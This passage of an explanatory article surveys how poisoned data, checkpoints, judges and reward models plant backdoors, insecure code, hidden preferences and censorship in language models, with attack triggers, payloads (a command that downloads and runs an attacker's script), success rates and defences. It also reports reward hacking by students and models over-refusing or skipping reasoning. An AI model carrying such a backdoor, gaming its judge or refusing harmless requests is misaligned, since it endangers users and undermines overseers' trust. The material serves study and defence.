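A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and checks the results. Suppose the code in a training example looks up customers by pasting whatever name a user types into a database command. A test that searches for "Smith" gets the right record, so the example passes. But someone who types database code instead of a name might be able to read or delete the whole table. The test doesn't reveal this because its author didn't think to try such an input.

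Filtering a teacher's programs by unit tests removes broken ones, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share that are insecure and may increase it. Suppose 40% of the programs are insecure, and 70% of those pass their tests. Suppose only 60% of the secure programs pass, because safety checks give a program more places to go wrong. Then about 44% of the filtered dataset will be insecure.

An attacker who writes the tests for a coding agent can make them reward insecure code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that improve their benchmark scores by rewriting their own tools and instructions. Some of its poisoned benchmarks included tests that a program could pass only by containing a backdoor. The best-scoring agent then put the backdoor in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks. This was unusual, as neither of the two models tested built a tool that added the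 backdoor by default. A less conspicuous flaw, a permissive way of loading data files, spread more easily. After a benchmark encouraged it, the agents kept using it on new tasks where the safe version would have been enough.

### Flaws that an attacker plants in the data

Chaudhari and colleagues used an attack called Biased-Roots to plant six biases, including insecure coding practices. The attack poisons a teacher model so that the bias appears in its ordinary answers. Its best-known success rates are for product advertisements, not insecure code.

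A targeted attack would be easier to find in code than in prose. If the poisoned teacher made the same mistake in most answers to one kind of task, the student's dataset would contain hundreds of copies of it, and a developer could notice that those answers had far more flaws than the others. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a mistake the teacher already makes often, but would then gain less from planting it.

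Thought-Transfer is harder to detect because it hides the payload in reasoning traces and leaves every final answer in the training data unchanged. Chaudhari and colleagues tested it with several payloads, including insecure code. A developer who scanned only the final answers would find nothing wrong. They would also have to scan any code in the traces, and then test the code that the finished student writes.

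### A command learned from half a million documents

The most thorough study of a hijacked agent, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, introduced the poison much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text in general. Researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and elsewhere trained Qwen3-type models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, after replacing up to 0.1% of it with poisoned text. They then turned each model into a terminal agent using only clean data, through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks with checkable results.

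The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time without updating the planted command. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which could already exist on that company's machines.

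They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change. The second kind worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts after learning from these documents, compared with 3.2% after learning from the conversations. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a learned response more easily than a false belief, because nothing in the clean data corrects the belief.

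The researchers drew 32 samples for each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command, so the 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent obeys the trigger nine times in ten. The table gives this rate and the single-sample rate, averaged over three training runs with the factual documents.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, one sample | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, one sample |
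|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 rate is relevant to an attacker who can wait, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. The single-sample rate better estimates what happens on one occasion, or how many poisoned examples the agent would write if it became a teacher. Together, the two rates show that the rare string worked on only some prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per sample, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

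Larger models were more vulnerable on average, but results varied greatly between runs. The any-of-32 rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The researchers expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation from three model sizes.

Unpoisoned models never produced the command. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts. They also scored about the same as unpoisoned models on clean tasks, so a benchmark would not reveal the backdoor.

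These controls are less convincing for the file-path trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up machines, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, which is already likely to prompt a command that downloads and runs something. The researchers excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests because such requests might act as triggers by themselves. They describe no control that uses the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The agent may have been reacting partly to the kind of request, and the difference between the two triggers may come partly from the different tasks.

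The attacker also needs about 500,000 documents to poison even 0.1% of the text. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the rare string and a single training run. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts when given 32 tries, compared with none without the trigger. A backdoor can evidently survive at that level, but it is weak.

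The study didn't distil the poisoned agents. A student trained on their answers to ordinary prompts would probably be clean, because the data would contain no copies of the command. The company named in the file-path trigger is an exception, because its ordinary prompts can contain the trigger. If that company collected 50,000 tasks from its own machines, and 300 were setup requests with its name in a path, the teacher would write the command into about 153 of its answers at the single-sample rate. In one of Sumit and colleagues' set-ups, a similar number of examples was enough to teach a student to refuse, though a command may be harder to learn.

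### When clean training strengthens the backdoor

In the pretraining study, reinforcement learning made little difference to the backdoor. The largest agent's any-of-32 rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Running the attacker's command did not help the agent complete its task, so the training gave the agent no incentive to run it.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned data to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. The tool always gave correct answers, so an agent that used it earned higher rewards than one that tried to solve the problem itself. After fine-tuning, the agents called the tool in 0% to 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning with clean data and a normal reward, they called it in 40% to 98% of cases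 when the inputs were like those used in training, and in 13% to 30% of cases on a separate test.

A simplified calculation shows how such a rare behaviour can become common. Suppose the agent calls the tool in 0.1% of attempts, and always succeeds with the tool but only half the time without it. If each round of training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to its success rate, the odds of calling the tool double every round. After ten rounds, the agent calls it about half the time.

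The same reasoning applies when a developer samples many solutions from a poisoned teacher and keeps only those that work. This filtering has little effect on how often a hidden flaw appears if the flaw doesn't affect the result, but it raises the share of solutions containing any planted behaviour that helps the teacher succeed.

The attacker's tool can also act as a second teacher that the developer doesn't know about. Zhang used its answers during reinforcement learning to give the agents preferences, such as for a brand, that remained even when they no longer called the tool. Language models that audited the agents for this kind of attack raised about 21 false alarms for every correct one (a precision of 4.5%). Testing an agent only after fine-tuning would have missed the problem almost completely, so developers need to repeat their tests during and after reinforcement learning.

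Experiments of this kind need little hardware. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in the models behind coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its reinforcement learning used four data-centre graphics cards and 100 to 200 tasks.

### Poisoned checkpoints

An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) doesn't need to tamper with the victim's training. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's study of post-training attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets can both lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Ordinary malware scanners offer little protection because they can find a malicious program packed into a model file, but a backdoor is a rule the model has learned, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

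The change to the weights can be tiny. *Trained to betray* shares two authors with Zeng, Severi and colleagues' *Lazare, veni foras*, which introduces a method called Lazarus. Some neurons in the last layers of a language model stay close to zero on almost every input. Lazarus rewrites a few of them so that, once the trigger has appeared, each one forces the next token of a malicious command. A command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the method's central idea by itself.

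In an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the command appear in 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the normal ones. Fitting the edit took only 23 example runs. In Qwen3.6-27B, one of two larger models that Zeng and colleagues describe as equally vulnerable, the rate was 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400.

Such a backdoor would probably be hard for a student to inherit. On normal inputs, the average KL divergence between the original agent and the edited one was 0.018 with the small set of examples and 0.002 with a larger one. In the earlier toy example, even the student that failed to copy a slight tendency to refuse had a larger divergence from its teacher, 0.043. A student trained on the edited agent's logits would have very little to learn the backdoor from unless its prompts contained the trigger.

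Without the original model for comparison, detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If ten checkpoints in 1,000 had a backdoor, the detectors would flag about nine of those and 96 clean ones. That is good enough for choosing which models to inspect more closely. A developer who can get the original weights from a trusted source could find the changes more easily by comparing the two files, which would show exactly which neurons had changed.

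### Static analysis and sandboxes

Static analysis looks for flaws in code without running it, for example by tracing whether text typed by a user can reach a database command. It is a sensible first filter for habitual flaws, which tend to follow known patterns. Suppose 30% of a dataset of 20,000 programs are insecure, and a scanner catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Deleting everything it flags would leave 15,000 programs, 16% of them insecure. This would nearly halve the insecure share but also discard 1,400 secure programs. Rewriting the flagged programs and scanning them again would avoid most of that loss.

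Short training examples make insecure code harder to detect. A ten-line function often doesn't show where its input comes from, so a scanner can't reliably determine whether an attacker could control it. Scanners also miss mistakes that depend on what a program is for, such as letting one customer view another's invoices.

Static analysis is even weaker against an attacker, who can run the same scanners and publish only poisoned examples that pass. The attacker can also leave the flaw out of the data. In TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-completion models, the poisoned examples omit the suspicious part of the payload but teach the model a pattern it can use to fill in the missing part. The factual documents in the pretraining study would also get past a filter that looked for suspicious agent conversations, because they read like normal technical notes.

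A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a developer can run code and record every file it changes and every server it contacts. If an agent's command downloads something from an unknown server, the download appears in the record even if the agent finishes its task, so a developer can delete that example before a student trains on it. Blocking unapproved connections during reinforcement learning should also stop an attack like Zhang's, because the agent can't use a blocked tool to earn rewards. The pretraining study recommends similar limits after release, including minimal permissions, lists of allowed commands and human approval for risky ones, none of which requires anyone to know the trigger.

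Sandboxes are much less useful for finding insecure programs. A web application with a database flaw behaves normally until someone attacks it, so developers have to test it with hostile inputs as well as the usual ones. A backdoored agent also behaves normally if its trigger is missing. Triggers such as company names in file paths are unlikely to appear in a generic test environment, so developers should run some of their tests in copies of the systems where the agent will work, with the real names of folders, projects and customers.

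## Compromised judges and reward models

A compromised AI judge or reward model can plant a behaviour in a student even if every teacher is clean. Developers may use its scores to decide which synthetic examples to keep, which of two answers is better, and which of the student's own answers to reward in reinforcement learning.

### How scores change a model

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on the winners. Suppose a share p of the answers mention a certain brand, and the judge overrates those answers so much that one of them always wins. The share of winners that mention the brand is then:

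1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model learns to mention the brand at that rate, the next round starts from the higher share. With eight answers per prompt, the share grows as follows:

| Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weaker bias would raise the share more slowly. A fair judge would leave it unchanged if answers with the brand were no better or worse than the rest.

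Reinforcement learning usually balances the judge's score against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If π is the model in training (the policy), π₀ is the starting model and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the aim is:

maximise over π the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In theory, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

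π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

A judge that adds a bonus b to every answer with some feature therefore multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(b/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise 148-fold, so a feature that appeared in 1% of answers would appear in 60%.

### Poisoned human feedback

Reward models often learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They measured how often the reward model scored the harmless answer in a test pair higher. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut this rate from 73% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the rate stayed at about 74%, even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

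Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. In Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned.

One reason for the gap is that 0.5% poison corrupts the reward model only slightly. The model still scores the harmless answer higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, so the policy's training signal is inconsistent. With 5% poison, that figure falls to 28%, and the reward model also favours the harmful answers by a wider margin. The attacker has less control in the second stage too, because the policy writes its own answers and the attacker can influence only the prompts. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to be rewarded for a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that a method designed to handle disagreement among annotators can tolerate some poison.

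A 3% share was enough if the policy trained for two passes instead of one, or if all the poisoned data concerned a single topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics. All these results are for a setup in which the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) later applied the attack to DPO and three similar methods and questioned their robustness.

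*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies poisoning that needs no trigger. The attacker adds comparisons that favour answers praising or criticising a target, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. These comparisons made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. The policy was first fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the same data, so it had already learned to mention the target before selection began.

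An attack counted as successful if the share of answers with the planted opinion was rising and had reached at least 10%. After three rounds of best-of-32 selection, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. Praise spread furthest, reaching at least 95% in ten of twelve cases, while criticism sometimes stayed below 3%. These figures count only the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest for each prompt, so they probably overstate how often the policy gives the opinion without that selection.

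Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend using different sources for the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data. When they had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policy's answers, it rarely chose one with the planted opinion until most of the answers contained it. They did not retrain the policy with the clean reward model, so the test supports the defence but does not show how well it works over several rounds.

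### A reward needs something to reward

A reward for triggered behaviour teaches a policy nothing unless the policy sometimes produces that behaviour on triggered prompts. This exploration condition follows from the formulas above, in which a share of zero stays at zero. It is easy to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's effect on training depends on its advantage:

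advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If none of the answers shows the behaviour, the attacker's bonus changes no score and has no effect. Suppose there are 200 triggered prompts with eight answers each. A policy that shows the behaviour in 5% of its answers will do so at least once for about 67 of the prompts. At 0.1%, it will do so for only one or two.

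Best-of-Venom fits this pattern. Every attack succeeded when the policy already gave the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers before selection. With one exception, success also required the reward model to prefer the poisoned answer to a good normal one at least 82.8% of the time. These thresholds come from comparing 24 attacks and may differ for other models.

An attacker can therefore poison the policy's earlier training or pick a behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Backdoors in RLVR*, using about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the data, and leaving the program that checked the answers unchanged. Safety training had made harmful answers rare but not eliminated them, and reinforcement learning made them common when the trigger was present.

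The same condition limits how well clean rewards can remove a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), training a poisoned agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks raised its task success rate from 35% to 45%, but the rate at which its backdoor worked only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, so the agent never lost a reward for responding to it.

### Backdoored judges

An attacker can also plant a trigger that makes a judge give high scores. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to put a trigger in all its answers, then poisoned 10% of the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge. The table shows the judge's scores out of 5 for answers to 80 prompts when the trigger was a rare word.

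| Attacker's access to the judge's data | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes good answers with the trigger on the web | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Labels a random part of the data | 1.4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Controls all the data, or publishes the judge's weights | 1.5 | 4.9 | 94% |

An attacker with full control raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning just 1% of the data. More access didn't always help. When the trigger was a writing style, the attacker who only labelled data got the top score for 85% of answers, compared with 62.5% for the attacker with full control.

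The most effective repair was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base. Tong and colleagues merged a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs. Both judges were poisoned, but merging them cut the rate of top scores from 94% to 0% and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers from 45% to 54%. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced top scores to 6% but lowered agreement to 35%. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt left top scores at 75%.

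BadJudge measured only the judges, not students trained with them. A student would earn the higher score only if it wrote the trigger itself, which is very unlikely if the trigger is a rare word. A rare-word backdoor is therefore more useful for cheating in a model comparison than for influencing a student. A writing style is a more dangerous trigger in training, because a student can start using it by chance.

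### What happens to the trained student

Some newer experiments trace how a judge's bias passes to the student. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an answer's normal score if the answer contains a chosen feature, which can be particular words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

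The student learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. It learned sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for blessings in the instruction tasks or for the special layout in the health tasks. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare for the student to discover, as the exploration condition would predict.

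The bias also made students worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the student scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the normal judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares chatbots, some biased students matched or slightly outscored the normally trained one. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for the same features, so a developer who relies on another AI judge could miss the damage.

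An attacker who can edit the rubric doesn't need access to the judge's weights or training data. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for natural-looking edits that kept a judge accurate on a benchmark but made it less accurate on a different set of prompts. In the worst case, the judge's agreement with human labels on safety comparisons fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, while its benchmark accuracy rose slightly. Human reviewers generally preferred the edited rubrics to the originals.

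The researchers then trained students with DPO on the judges' labels. An independent AI judge compared students trained with the edited rubrics to students trained with the originals, and preferred the edited-rubric students only 40% to 43% of the time for helpfulness and 24% to 42% for safety. In one example, the edited rubric treated refusal as the safest response, and the student began to refuse harmless requests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that replacing the rubric afterwards does not undo what the student has learned.

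### Preferences hidden in scores

A judge's scores can also carry a preference unrelated to the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B student write lists of numbers. A copy of the model, told to love a particular animal, then chose the best and worst list for each prompt. Training on these choices increased the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it, although the effect was weak for pandas. To make the choices, the researchers compared the exact probabilities the judge gave each list with and without the instruction, which is more information than an ordinary judge's verdict contains.

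Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether ordinary GRPO scores are enough to pass a judge's preference to a student in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and judges with different favourite animals scored them. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of 48 set-ups. When the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between the judges, the effect disappeared in both set-ups where they tried this.

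The effects were small. In a typical successful case, the relative likelihood of two animals' names differed by about 6% between students with different judges. The animal that students actually named changed in only two set-ups, which could be chance. Results for judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers are more worrying. These judges affected the student's preferences in seven of 12 set-ups and its answers in four, though in two of the seven the student moved away from what the judge favoured.

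Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a selection method that works across models. A teacher with a hidden instruction selects examples from an existing preference dataset, and different students trained on that selection become more sycophantic or misaligned. As in Phantom Transfer, ordinary answers may give a judge more ways to express a preference than lists of numbers do. The paper also introduces SALVE, a detector that searches for a prompt that would explain the selection. An AI auditor can then use that prompt to predict how the student's behaviour will change.

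### Several judges and human checks

Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same fault. Ding and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges that all followed the same edited rubric. The vote recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy, and the worst loss was still 25.7 points. Judges can also share a fault that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a student trained with reinforcement learning stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, because its judge accepted them as correct. Judges from several model families had the same weakness. The researchers repaired it by training judges on solutions that were cut off after the first segment and labelled as wrong.

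Using different judges should help more when only one of them has a fault, such as a backdoor or a hidden liking for an animal. The protection depends on how the developer combines their scores. If one of three judges adds 3 points to answers with a certain feature, the average rises by 1 point, which may be enough for those answers to win every close comparison. The median is much less sensitive to a single faulty judge. Replacing detailed scores with rankings is not a reliable defence, since Kim and Choi found no detectable change in transfer when they did so.

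Human labels can expose a biased judge if they cover the prompts on which the student will train. Ding and colleagues required one set of rubrics to pass a second human-labelled benchmark. This reduced the damage in three of four cases but did not shrink the 27.9-point loss. With 100 human-labelled comparisons from the affected prompts, a developer would expect the judge to match about 83 of the labels before the edit and 55 after it, a drop that would be hard to miss. The smallest loss, 4.6 points, would take about 900 comparisons to detect reliably, even if the developer knew the judge's original accuracy exactly.

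Human checks can still miss a trigger, and dishonest annotators may have supplied the labels. As the student trains, developers can also score its answers with a second judge that uses a separately written rubric and doesn't influence the training. People can then read the answers on which the two judges disagree most.

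## Censorship and other hidden behaviour inherited from open-weight teachers

A teacher can have unwanted behaviour even if nobody has attacked it. Its developer may have trained it to avoid certain subjects, or it may have learned the behaviour by accident, and someone who downloads it to generate training data may not know about either. The most thoroughly measured example is political censorship in Chinese open-weight models. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) explain in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that China's rules for generative AI require conformity with state ideology. Anyone abroad who builds on a model trained to follow those rules may inherit its restrictions.

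### Refusals, official answers and omissions

Counting refusals misses most of this censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored, after removing any that models from OpenAI or Meta treated as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

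R1 also leaves material out of its answers. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics, but with so few, there was about a 10% chance of seeing no cases even if the true rate was also 11.1%. The measure is also rough, because an answer can discuss a subject without repeating the words in the question.

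Censorship also varies with the language of the question. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A developer who tests a student only in English could therefore miss most of what it inherited.

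### What DeepSeek's own students inherited

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models built from existing Qwen and Llama models. Two studies differ widely on how much censorship these students have. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of the answers. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found far more when they gave three of the Qwen students 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. The last column of the table counts answers that skipped the reasoning but contained no refusal phrase.

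| Student | Harmful prompts refused | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts, reasoning skipped | Skipped without refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% | 33.2% |

Many of the answers in the last column followed the Chinese government's position, so the refusal rates again understate the censorship.

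Some of the refusals may not have come from R1. One of the two prompt collections consisted of questions that an older Qwen model had refused. The other is probably the one for which Naseh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of prompts. But ordinary caution can't explain the skipped reasoning, because the students skipped it for at most 5.1% of harmful prompts and had learned to write a separate block of reasoning from R1's data.

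The two teams may have started the students' answers differently. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker that opens the reasoning, so that the model doesn't skip its reasoning. Cyberey and Evans left it out. If Naseh and colleagues' software added it, their students would have had to reason about every question, and reasoning removes most of the censorship. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 itself reason, it gave full answers to 97.9% of the prompts it had previously censored. A student that passes a censorship test with the line break could therefore still censor its answers without it.

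Comparing a student with its original model gives clearer evidence of inheritance. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, had models list topics they might refuse to discuss, then tested each topic with several requests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student of R1 refused requests about subjects including Taiwan, human rights and protests in China. Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained on R1's answers, discussed all of these. The researchers note that their method can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training.

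A student model can learn to censor from just a few censored answers in its training data. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. With ten copies of a single refusal, it censored 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects, and the student sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. The problem was hard to detect from its benchmark scores. With 30 censored answers, the student scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% for a student trained without them.

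### Training on finance, mathematics or code

If the coverage argument is right, a student distilled only on mathematics or code should not inherit most of the censorship, because the teacher has nothing to censor in those subjects. Even sensitive material doesn't always trigger censorship. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and saw no censorship in either task. The risk is greatest in general datasets that include direct questions about politics or history.

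CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested distillation on a narrow dataset in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then compared the models on 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and one about another country. One pair asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine on bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. For the Holodomor, it named Stalin and put the toll at three to five million. The GPT-OSS-120B student attributed the Chinese famine to collectivisation and inflated grain quotas.

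Four AI judges from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how fully and accurately it dealt with the facts. The table shows 100 minus the average score, so higher figures mean more censorship. It covers the 76 pairs on core political subjects.

| Model | China-sensitive question | Comparison question | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
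| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student taught by DeepSeek was no more censored than the original model. The other 76 pairs covered economic events that matter more to a financial firm, such as a freeze on deposits at banks in Henan province. They were a weaker test because there was much less censorship for a student to inherit. The averages over all 152 pairs imply a gap on the economic questions of about 19 points for DeepSeek and about 7 for the original GPT-OSS.

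The training method also gave DeepSeek little influence. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla explains that the researchers inserted a hint where the student had made a mistake and trained the student on roughly the next 100 tokens. *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, reports that DeepSeek wrote only the hints and the student wrote the continuations, although Yu and colleagues refer to "DeepSeek's continuations". Penligent counts 176 such examples, or fewer than 18,000 tokens of training text.

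The student that wrote its own hints did as well on financial reasoning as the one taught by DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether the DeepSeek-taught student inherited even its financial skill from DeepSeek or merely learned to correct its own mistakes. Training a student on thousands of complete DeepSeek answers would have been a harder test.

Several commenters on Hacker News called the result obvious, because none of the training data concerned sensitive Chinese subjects. Gorlla replied that the team had expected it but wanted data from a realistic project. The experiment does test whether censorship can pass through unrelated text, as a love of owls can. But that effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and these two had different ones. Gorlla said that CTGT planned to try a student from a Chinese model family such as Qwen. Semafor, the news outlet that first reported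 the work, noted that the experiment covered only one pair of models and didn't test refusals on general safety grounds.

Current evidence supports using a censored teacher to train an unrelated student on a narrow technical task. It is much less informative about a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher, or about training on general datasets.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Political training may also affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without these details and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This increase of about 8 percentage points, or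 43% of the original rate, is the source of the widely repeated claim that such political details make R1's code up to 50% more vulnerable.

That example is less certain than the headline suggests. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt and ran each of 50 tasks five times, so each version produced 250 programs. With that many programs, chance alone can move a rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction, and a company is likely to choose one of the larger differences as its example. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all had statistically significant effects. Overall rates for each group would be stronger evidence than a single combination, but the company didn't publish them. An AI judge identified the vulnerable code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

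In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without outside filters, so this behaviour came from the weights.

CrowdStrike also tested R1's 70-billion-parameter Llama student and found the same biases, often more extreme. But it gives no figures for this student and reports no comparison with the Llama model that DeepSeek started from, so it isn't clear how much of the bias came from R1. If R1 was the source, the coding examples used to train the student would not easily explain the bias, because few of them are likely to mention Tibet or Uyghurs. The student might instead have learned a general aversion to these subjects from R1's political answers, and that aversion then affected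 its code.

These findings don't show that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given certain names negative associations, which then made the model behave badly in other ways, much as training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. An 8-point increase is also a very weak effect compared with deliberately planted backdoors, which often work on more than 90% of triggered prompts. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". Less secure code harms users whether the cause is an accident or an attack, but the two call for different responses. If the cause is accidental, developers should look for similar effects around any subject that was a heavy focus of a model's political or safety training.

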